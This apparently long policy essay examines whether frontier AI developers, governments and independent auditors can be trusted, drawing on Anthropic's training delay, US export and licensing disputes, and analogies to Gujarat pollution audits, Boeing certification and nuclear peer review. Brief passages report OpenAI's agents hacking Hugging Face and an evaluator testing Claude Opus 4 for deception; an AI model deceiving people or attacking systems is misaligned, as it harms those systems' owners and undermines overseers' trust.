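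This answer works well for startups but less well for mid-sized rivals. If complying with a rule costs $20 million, that is 4% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but about 0.03% for Anthropic, whose annual revenue Kahn put at $65 billion in August 2026. Still, publishing a safety protocol costs far less than $20 million, so SB 53 is an unlikely tool for destroying competitors.

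The charge is harder to answer when safety rules would restrict open-weight models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Sacks has argued that Anthropic wants rules that would in effect ban cheaper open-source models. Yann LeCun, a leading advocate of open models who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November 2025. The economist Luis Garicano wrote that open weights threaten frontier companies' profits, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*.

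An exemption for small companies would not remove this suspicion, because a rule could still require safeguards that no open-weight model can guarantee. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. This is a safety problem, but a strict rule to solve it would also remove Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Amodei told critics in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, which leaves the details open.

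Those details matter more now because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. Sacks replied to such ideas by warning of a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. A licensing agency would be a risky way for Anthropic to seek an advantage because it could delay Anthropic's models too, but an established company with many lawyers can usually bear a delay better than a new one.

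Anthropic's critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI startups can lose money if regulation makes startups harder to build. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's case for rules because of the company's motives should similarly discount Sacks's case against them. That leaves each proposal to be judged on its content, such as whom it exempts and how much it costs a large developer compared with a small one.

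### Promises kept and broken

People can also judge developers' motives by whether they kept past promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working out how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told a reporter that the team had never received anything close to that share.

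Anthropic also weakened a promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it got credit for the promise.

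Other commitments have held up better. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and in October it reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The findings were awkward for a company calling for restraint, a contrast ABC News drew in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A company that only wanted to look good would have had a reason to avoid such scrutiny.

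OpenAI's safety framework also seems to have had some effect. Kahn reports that the company paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. OpenAI attributed its new controls to both the hack and an unreleased model that had reached the framework's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Because the pause followed a public embarrassment, it is hard to know whether the framework alone would have led to it.

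Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but developers broke the promises that were harder to keep. A developer that gives up a fifth of its computing power, or stops while rivals continue, could lose its place at the frontier. Admitting a few evaluators carries much less risk. People therefore have some reason to expect developers to keep their easier promises and to doubt those that would matter most in a close race.

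### Public support and political money

Public support for regulation is far stronger than politics so far reflects. In September 2026, 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that people rank AI low compared with other issues, and argues that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public ranks low. It predicts that policy will favour the technology industry unless the public mobilises. Stigler's logic applies again here, since a voter who mildly supports a rule has less influence than a company that strongly opposes it.

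AI companies and their investors have spent millions on lobbying and elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million. The political group Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 for the 2026 elections. It wants a single national framework instead of differing state AI laws, and its donors include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

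Donations show how much companies care about a rule, but not why. Altman has welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and Brockman's donation is compatible with wanting that or with wanting to block state laws while Congress does nothing. Anthropic's $20 million shows that it is willing to spend money to support rules, but Stigler would expect the same of a company seeking rules that favour it.

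### The dispute over slowing down

These suspicions came together in the autumn of 2026, when developers began to say that AI was advancing too fast. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The statement said that competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

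In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wanted the government to narrowly waive antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

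Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that subscribers would get less for their money. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own. They complained that the companies wanted to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

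Whatever its legal merits, the suit raises a real problem with treating a joint slowdown as evidence of good intentions. If every developer slows down equally, none loses its place and all save money on the race, so a selfish company might like the arrangement as much as a careful one. Slowing down alone is much more expensive, because customers and researchers can move to a rival. But a company that fears the race would also ask for a joint slowdown, since slowing down alone may achieve little if others carry on.

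By contrast, Public Citizen and three other groups sued in a California court on 12 November to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit names Meta as well as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company. It relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

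Developers thus face one suit for agreeing to slow down and another for failing to stop. The suit over failing to stop could also change how people interpret warnings. If a court holds a warning against the company that issued it, warning the public becomes expensive, and people have more reason to believe the developers that still do it. But those developers may decide to say less, leaving the public with fewer but more credible warnings. That would be a bad exchange because the companies know the most about the danger.

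### Was Anthropic's delay a costly signal?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

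A costly signal of good motives works only if a badly motivated company wouldn't send it. Let *L* be what a developer loses in revenue and competitive position by delaying, *B* what it gains from looking careful, and *S* the value it places on the extra safety. A developer that cares about safety will delay if *B* + *S* is greater than *L*, while one that doesn't care will delay only if *B* alone is greater than *L*. A delay therefore distinguishes the two only when *L* lies between *B* and *B* + *S*.

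Suppose *L* is 100 and *S* is 40. If looking careful is worth 80, only the developer that cares about safety will delay, so the public can learn something about developers' motives from who delays. If looking careful is worth 120, both developers will delay, and the public learns nothing about their motives.

Amodei argues that *L* was large. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved over 100 staff to safety work and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead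 for its mission.

Critics argue that the delay achieves very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how fast AI will improve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives.

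| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (60-day wait) |

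The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers will continue to observe those periods while AI progress accelerates. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. Both sets of estimates rest on the same model, so their rough agreement does not confirm either.

The pretraining delay probably has such a small effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have.

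The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

These criticisms mostly concern what the public gains from the delay, but its strength as a signal depends on what the company loses. A measure can be a costly signal even if it makes nobody safer. The estimate of two to three days suggests that Anthropic's research will hardly fall behind and that the main cost is selling the next model later. It does not by itself show that the delay cost the company little.

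Anthropic also got some benefits in return that a selfish company would want. It used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. Better security protects the public, and it also protects the company's valuable models from theft.

Anthropic had much to gain from looking careful in November 2026. It had just sold shares to the public, faced two lawsuits, and would soon have to deal with a Congress whose new majority wanted to regulate AI. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons in one morning, but this rise gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

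The 14-day wait is similarly ambiguous. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. A cynic would say that Anthropic chose a wait that would do it little harm, but a sincere company would also accept a longer wait more readily if its rivals had to wait too.

The delay seems to be some evidence of good intentions, but weak evidence. Anthropic probably gave something up by waiting, but outsiders can't tell how much, or even confirm that it would otherwise have started training in November. People who already trusted Anthropic can reasonably trust it a little more, but others have little reason to change their minds. January may provide a better test, because Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safety and security are still not good enough. If it did so while rivals released better models, it would lose more, and outsiders could see what it was losing.

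## What happens when the government is distrusted as well?

People who distrust developers have a reason to want a public regulator, but only if they think it is able and willing to control the companies. Many Americans doubt this. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54%.

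People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough, while 27% expected it to go too far. This fits the attitude Aghion and colleagues described, that government is bad but business is worse. People with that attitude may still expect little from AI rules, or refuse to give anything up for them.

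### How much does political trust matter?

Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, combined 61 papers containing 329 estimates of how trust in political institutions relates to what people do and want. Each number below is roughly a correlation among people who are alike on the other factors the studies controlled for.

| Outcome | Link with political trust (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| COVID-related behaviour and attitudes, such as following health rules | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) |
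| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) |
| Support for more generous immigration policy | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Support for government spending | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Voting in elections | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
| Voting for parties that reject the mainstream | −0.05 (−0.06 to −0.03) |
| Protests, boycotts and similar activities | About 0 |

The average correlation was 0.08, which Devine calls small to moderate. If half the population trusts the government and half supports a policy, that correlation means 54% of those who trust the government support the policy, compared with 46% of those who don't.

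Even these modest links may not be effects of trust. About 77% of the data came from surveys that measured everything at once, and right-leaning people, for example, may both distrust the government and want it to spend less. The average hardly changed when Devine left out the observational studies, which is somewhat reassuring, but only 6% of the data came from experiments.

Public distrust probably does less damage to compliance with AI rules than it did to compliance with COVID rules. A lockdown fails if millions of people ignore it, whereas a rule on frontier AI has to bind only a few companies. Some political scientists argue that trust affects public support for a policy only when the policy requires a sacrifice. Safety tests mostly cost developers money, but a long slowdown could also deprive the public of better medicines or cheaper services. Distrust of government may therefore weaken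 support for a slowdown more than support for tests.

Devine also found little sign that distrustful people turn to protest. They vote slightly less and seem more likely to withdraw from politics than to demand better government. A regulator that loses the public's trust may therefore face less pressure to improve than one might expect.

### Three grounds for distrust

A regulator may know too little to control the companies. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the British government was "largely reliant on external expertise from industry" to understand AI systems, according to PoliticsHome. If officials rely mainly on a developer to learn what its model can do, they will struggle to notice when the developer is wrong.

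Knowledge is also of limited use without strong penalties. Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* describes a member of a British citizens' council on biometrics who worried that large technology companies might find penalties insignificant. The worry is reasonable, since a $100 million fine would equal a little over half a day's sales for Anthropic at the annual revenue of $65 billion that Kahn reported in August.

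People may also think that officials are too close to the industry. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's British poll, 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest when regulating AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. People can fear something without expecting it, and fewer might have reported this fear if the question had not suggested it. But 89% in the same poll supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, as TechRound reports, so many respondents must have held both views. This suggests that they want a regulator independent of ministers as well as of companies.

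British ministers have given some grounds for distrust. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out about eighteen months later that the government had still not proposed a bill.

The remaining reason to distrust a government is that it may use its power over AI to reward friends and punish critics. The United States in 2026 is the clearest example.

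### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its stated aim was to deal with the national security risks of advanced AI without burdening the industry. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government choose together. The order says it does not require licensing.

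Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* objects that the order leaves "trusted partner" undefined, sets no limit on how long early access lasts, and has agencies design the framework only with developers. It argues that the largest developers could use this arrangement to "borrow the legitimacy of the state" and keep out smaller competitors. They could gain legitimacy this way only among people who see the state as at least somewhat legitimate.

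Ten days later the government showed it could also act without a developer's consent. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

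Officials did have a safety reason, apparently a fear that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defences. The worry was plausible, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face the following month.

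Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specific details, that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer, which also says dangerous models probably need government oversight, called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. It added that the government's existing feud with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge.

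A feud like this makes an official warning less informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the government would withdraw 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. After a withdrawal, they should put the chance of danger at 80%. If the government dislikes the developer enough to withdraw 40% of its safe models, they should put the chance at only 33%. A government suspected of retaliating against a developer therefore finds it harder to warn people about a real hazard.

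The order lasted 19 days, until 1 July, but it also affected other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to Stratfor, the company said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that no developer could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

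The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the lack of legal limits. Other critics think the government should not review models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the idea before Trump signed the order. A better legal process would address the Center's main objection, but not the objection to review itself.

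### A secret framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, but it would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority behind it. In the group's view, an administration with a record of retaliating against companies should not expect blind trust (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

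On 30 October officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), these included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". To withhold it, officials claimed exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal discussions.

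Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. Knowing the framework's legal basis seems much less likely to help an attacker. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public does not even know which models the framework covers. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner imagines a president secretly giving one party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the present secrecy prevents outsiders from ruling it out.

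### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with a defence contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work.

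The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, because the military might come to depend on a system its supplier could alter. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, and that it normally reserved the supply-risk label for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic says the government is shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration.

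The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the court found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

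People on either side can therefore cite a court that agreed with them. The dispute also affects safety commitments, because a developer has less reason to insist on limits to how customers use its models when doing so could lose it government business, even if the public would trust it more.

### Which remedies would help?

Lawmakers could create an independent regulator by statute, with its own budget and technical staff, and leaders whom politicians cannot easily dismiss. The statute could define in advance what makes a model too dangerous to release. This would partly address all three grounds for distrust, although the regulator would still have to recruit many of its experts from the industry. Legal separation doesn't guarantee trust, as Japan discovered with its nuclear regulator after Fukushima. In the United States, the president would also normally have to sign the bill, even though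 it would limit presidential discretion.

Publishing reasons for its decisions would cost a government less than creating a new agency. It could keep its test questions secret but publish its legal authority, its general criteria and a short explanation each time it restricts a model. Outsiders could then check whether it treats a company it dislikes more harshly than a rival with similar test results. People who already distrust the government may dismiss the explanations as pretexts, so published reasons are more useful if an independent body can check them.

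Courts can do this, but slowly. The appeals court heard Anthropic's case on 19 May and took just over four months to decide it, while the ban on Fable and Mythos lasted less than three weeks. Judges may also defer to the government on security. In April, the same court refused to suspend the designation without having to decide whether Claude was dangerous. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war.

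The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. The time limit seems especially useful because officials could act quickly in an emergency but would soon have to justify extending the restriction, and the developer would not have to win a lawsuit to get its model back.

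### Would people trust an international body more?

People who distrust their own government might prefer a regulator above the national level. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, which Stanford HAI summarises, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and few frontier developers of its own, so people may see it as more active and less compromised. But the survey included several EU countries, whose citizens probably raised its score.

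The result is also only weak evidence that people want an international regulator. Respondents generally trusted their own country most. In Anthropic's survey, Americans trusted international bodies no more than the federal government to make decisions about AI. The EU can restrict what developers sell in Europe, but it has little power over what they build in California.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, calling on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

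The G20 includes both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, so an agreement could cover companies that European law cannot. But because the G20 works by consensus, the compact could be only as strict as its most reluctant member allows, and President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI. The G20 also has no inspectors, and the compact's independent checks would add little trust if each government chose its own checkers.

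Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter (2026) reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. There is a case for this order, since a country acting alone may drive developers elsewhere. But Britons who expect ministers to favour technology companies may see international talks as another way to delay a law. Passing the bill first would be better evidence against that suspicion, because it would risk the partnerships that people think the government is protecting.

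## What makes independent oversight credible?

An overseer can be independent in some respects but not others. Somebody has to appoint it, pay it, give it access to whatever it inspects, decide what it may publish, and stop the activity it oversees if the findings are bad enough. For example, a university researcher with a government grant doesn't need a developer's money, but can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and has no power to delay its release.

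The public seems to care a lot about whether an overseer can stop an activity. In Slovic's study of news about a nuclear plant, the only good news that raised trust much was a citizens' board that could shut the plant down. Whether an overseer reports honestly probably depends more on who appoints and pays it, and there is unusually good evidence on this from India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

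In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

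The system still worked badly. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and made four changes there:

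- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

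To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts little attention.

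| Outcome | Under the old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 23 points lower |
| Gap between reported and repeated readings | −0.30 standard deviations | Smaller by 0.21 |
| Actual pollution, all types | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Actual water pollution | – | 0.30 standard deviations lower |
| Actual air pollution | – | No significant change |
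| Actual readings within the limit | 57% | No significant change |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the reform changed auditors' incentives and did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where it exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest audits seem to have helped only where the regulator was ready to act on them.

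The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of the difference in pollution, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimated effect by a third to a half.

J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the results led the regulator to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015. However, the experiment measured whether auditors deserved trust, and nobody asked the plants' neighbours whether they trusted the auditors more.

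### Boeing's employees as inspectors

Inspectors and companies are much more closely tied in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because manufacturers have more engineers and know their own designs better. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who could act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected these employees, paid them and controlled their careers.

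Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

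The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but the people who knew the reasons for concern worked for Boeing. A regulator's power to block a product is of limited use if it relies on the company to learn when to use that power. The failure also damaged the FAA's standing abroad. Other regulators had usually followed its lead, but China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Congress later gave the agency more control over which company employees could act on its behalf.

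Amodei has proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that a regulator should block or reverse the release of any that fail. Such an agency would have the same reason as the FAA to delegate its work.

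### Confidential inspections of nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other power companies. It grades the plant and tells the company's chief executive the result. Chief executives also hear about each other's grades at an annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

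By most of the five measures, INPO isn't independent. The industry governs it, pays for it and keeps its reports confidential. But its inspectors have a reason to be tough on their colleagues. After Three Mile Island, power companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, a shared risk that Joseph Rees described in the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

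Safety seems to have improved, since emergency shutdowns at American reactors were much rarer by the 2000s than around 1980. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. The system also has gaps. For years, neither INPO nor the government's inspectors noticed that acid was eating through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found the hole in 2002.

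INPO can hardly have built much public trust directly, because the public never sees its grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the government to withhold INPO reports from a project of Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued AI developers in November 2026. The nuclear industry feared that plant workers would be less candid if outsiders could read what they said. Publishing the reports might therefore make them less honest, but without them residents have nothing to judge.

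Confidential peer inspection, which INPO runs for American nuclear plants, might also make AI safer. One developer's disaster could bring strict rules for all, so AI developers, like nuclear operators, have some interest in each other's conduct. But when INPO was founded in 1979, American power companies mostly had local monopolies and could share problems without losing customers. AI developers compete fiercely, and a rival's inspector could learn a lot from an unreleased model. Chatbot subscribers have sued developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down, so a private inspection group run by developers would probably be suspected of collusion too. INPO also works alongside a public regulator that can close a plant, and most countries have no regulator with similar power over frontier AI.

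### Who oversees frontier AI?

No current arrangement for overseeing frontier AI is independent of developers in all five respects.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who grants access | Who hears the findings | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors after the reform | Random draw | Central fund | State rules | Regulator and plant | Regulator |
| Boeing's FAA representatives | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | FAA | FAA |
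| INPO | Nuclear industry | Nuclear industry | Plants, as members | Mainly the plant's owner | Government regulator |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Government | Taxpayers | Developer | Developer, government and partly the public | No one |
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Developer invites them | Mostly donors, with some help from developers | Developer | Developer and often the public | Developer |
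| Evaluators under the EU code | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer | EU regulator | EU regulator |
| Illinois auditors from 2028 | Developer | Developer | State law | Set by state law | No one, but the state can fine |

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, takes no money from developers, but it can test their models only with their agreement because no British law obliges them to hand one over. Britain publishes findings but has no power to stop a release. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also relied on voluntary agreements. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency has had its own classified tests, and the US government has shown that it can force a developer to withdraw a model, though it has not published the findings behind its use of that power.

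Outside evaluators' access and freedom to publish vary. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers still couldn't know what an unreviewed report would have contained. METR's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic provides more access.

Apollo Research's evaluation of Claude Opus 4 shows how little formal power an evaluator has. In 2025 Apollo, a British group that tests whether models deceive people, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of the model, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version after further training. The advice may well have been useful, but Anthropic decided whether to follow it and whether to make it public.

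Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes AVERI in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that is working out how to make third-party auditing effective and universal, though it is sometimes mistaken for an auditor itself. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that he launched it in January 2026 with the message that AI companies should not grade their own homework. It had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Their money shows that some insiders want more scrutiny, but a sceptic could also see it as another tie to the industry.

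### The European code and American state laws

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough and for developers that have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the profession grow.

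Developers choose their own evaluators under the code, but the Act compensates for this by letting the European Commission demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. On paper, this is the strongest arrangement in the table, provided the Commission has enough expertise to use its powers.

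In July 2026, Illinois went further than the other American states by requiring developers to have an independent audit every year. The audits become compulsory in January 2028, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for publication, so it improves on two of the five parts. However, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer hires the auditor, so appointment and payment resemble those in Gujarat before the reform.

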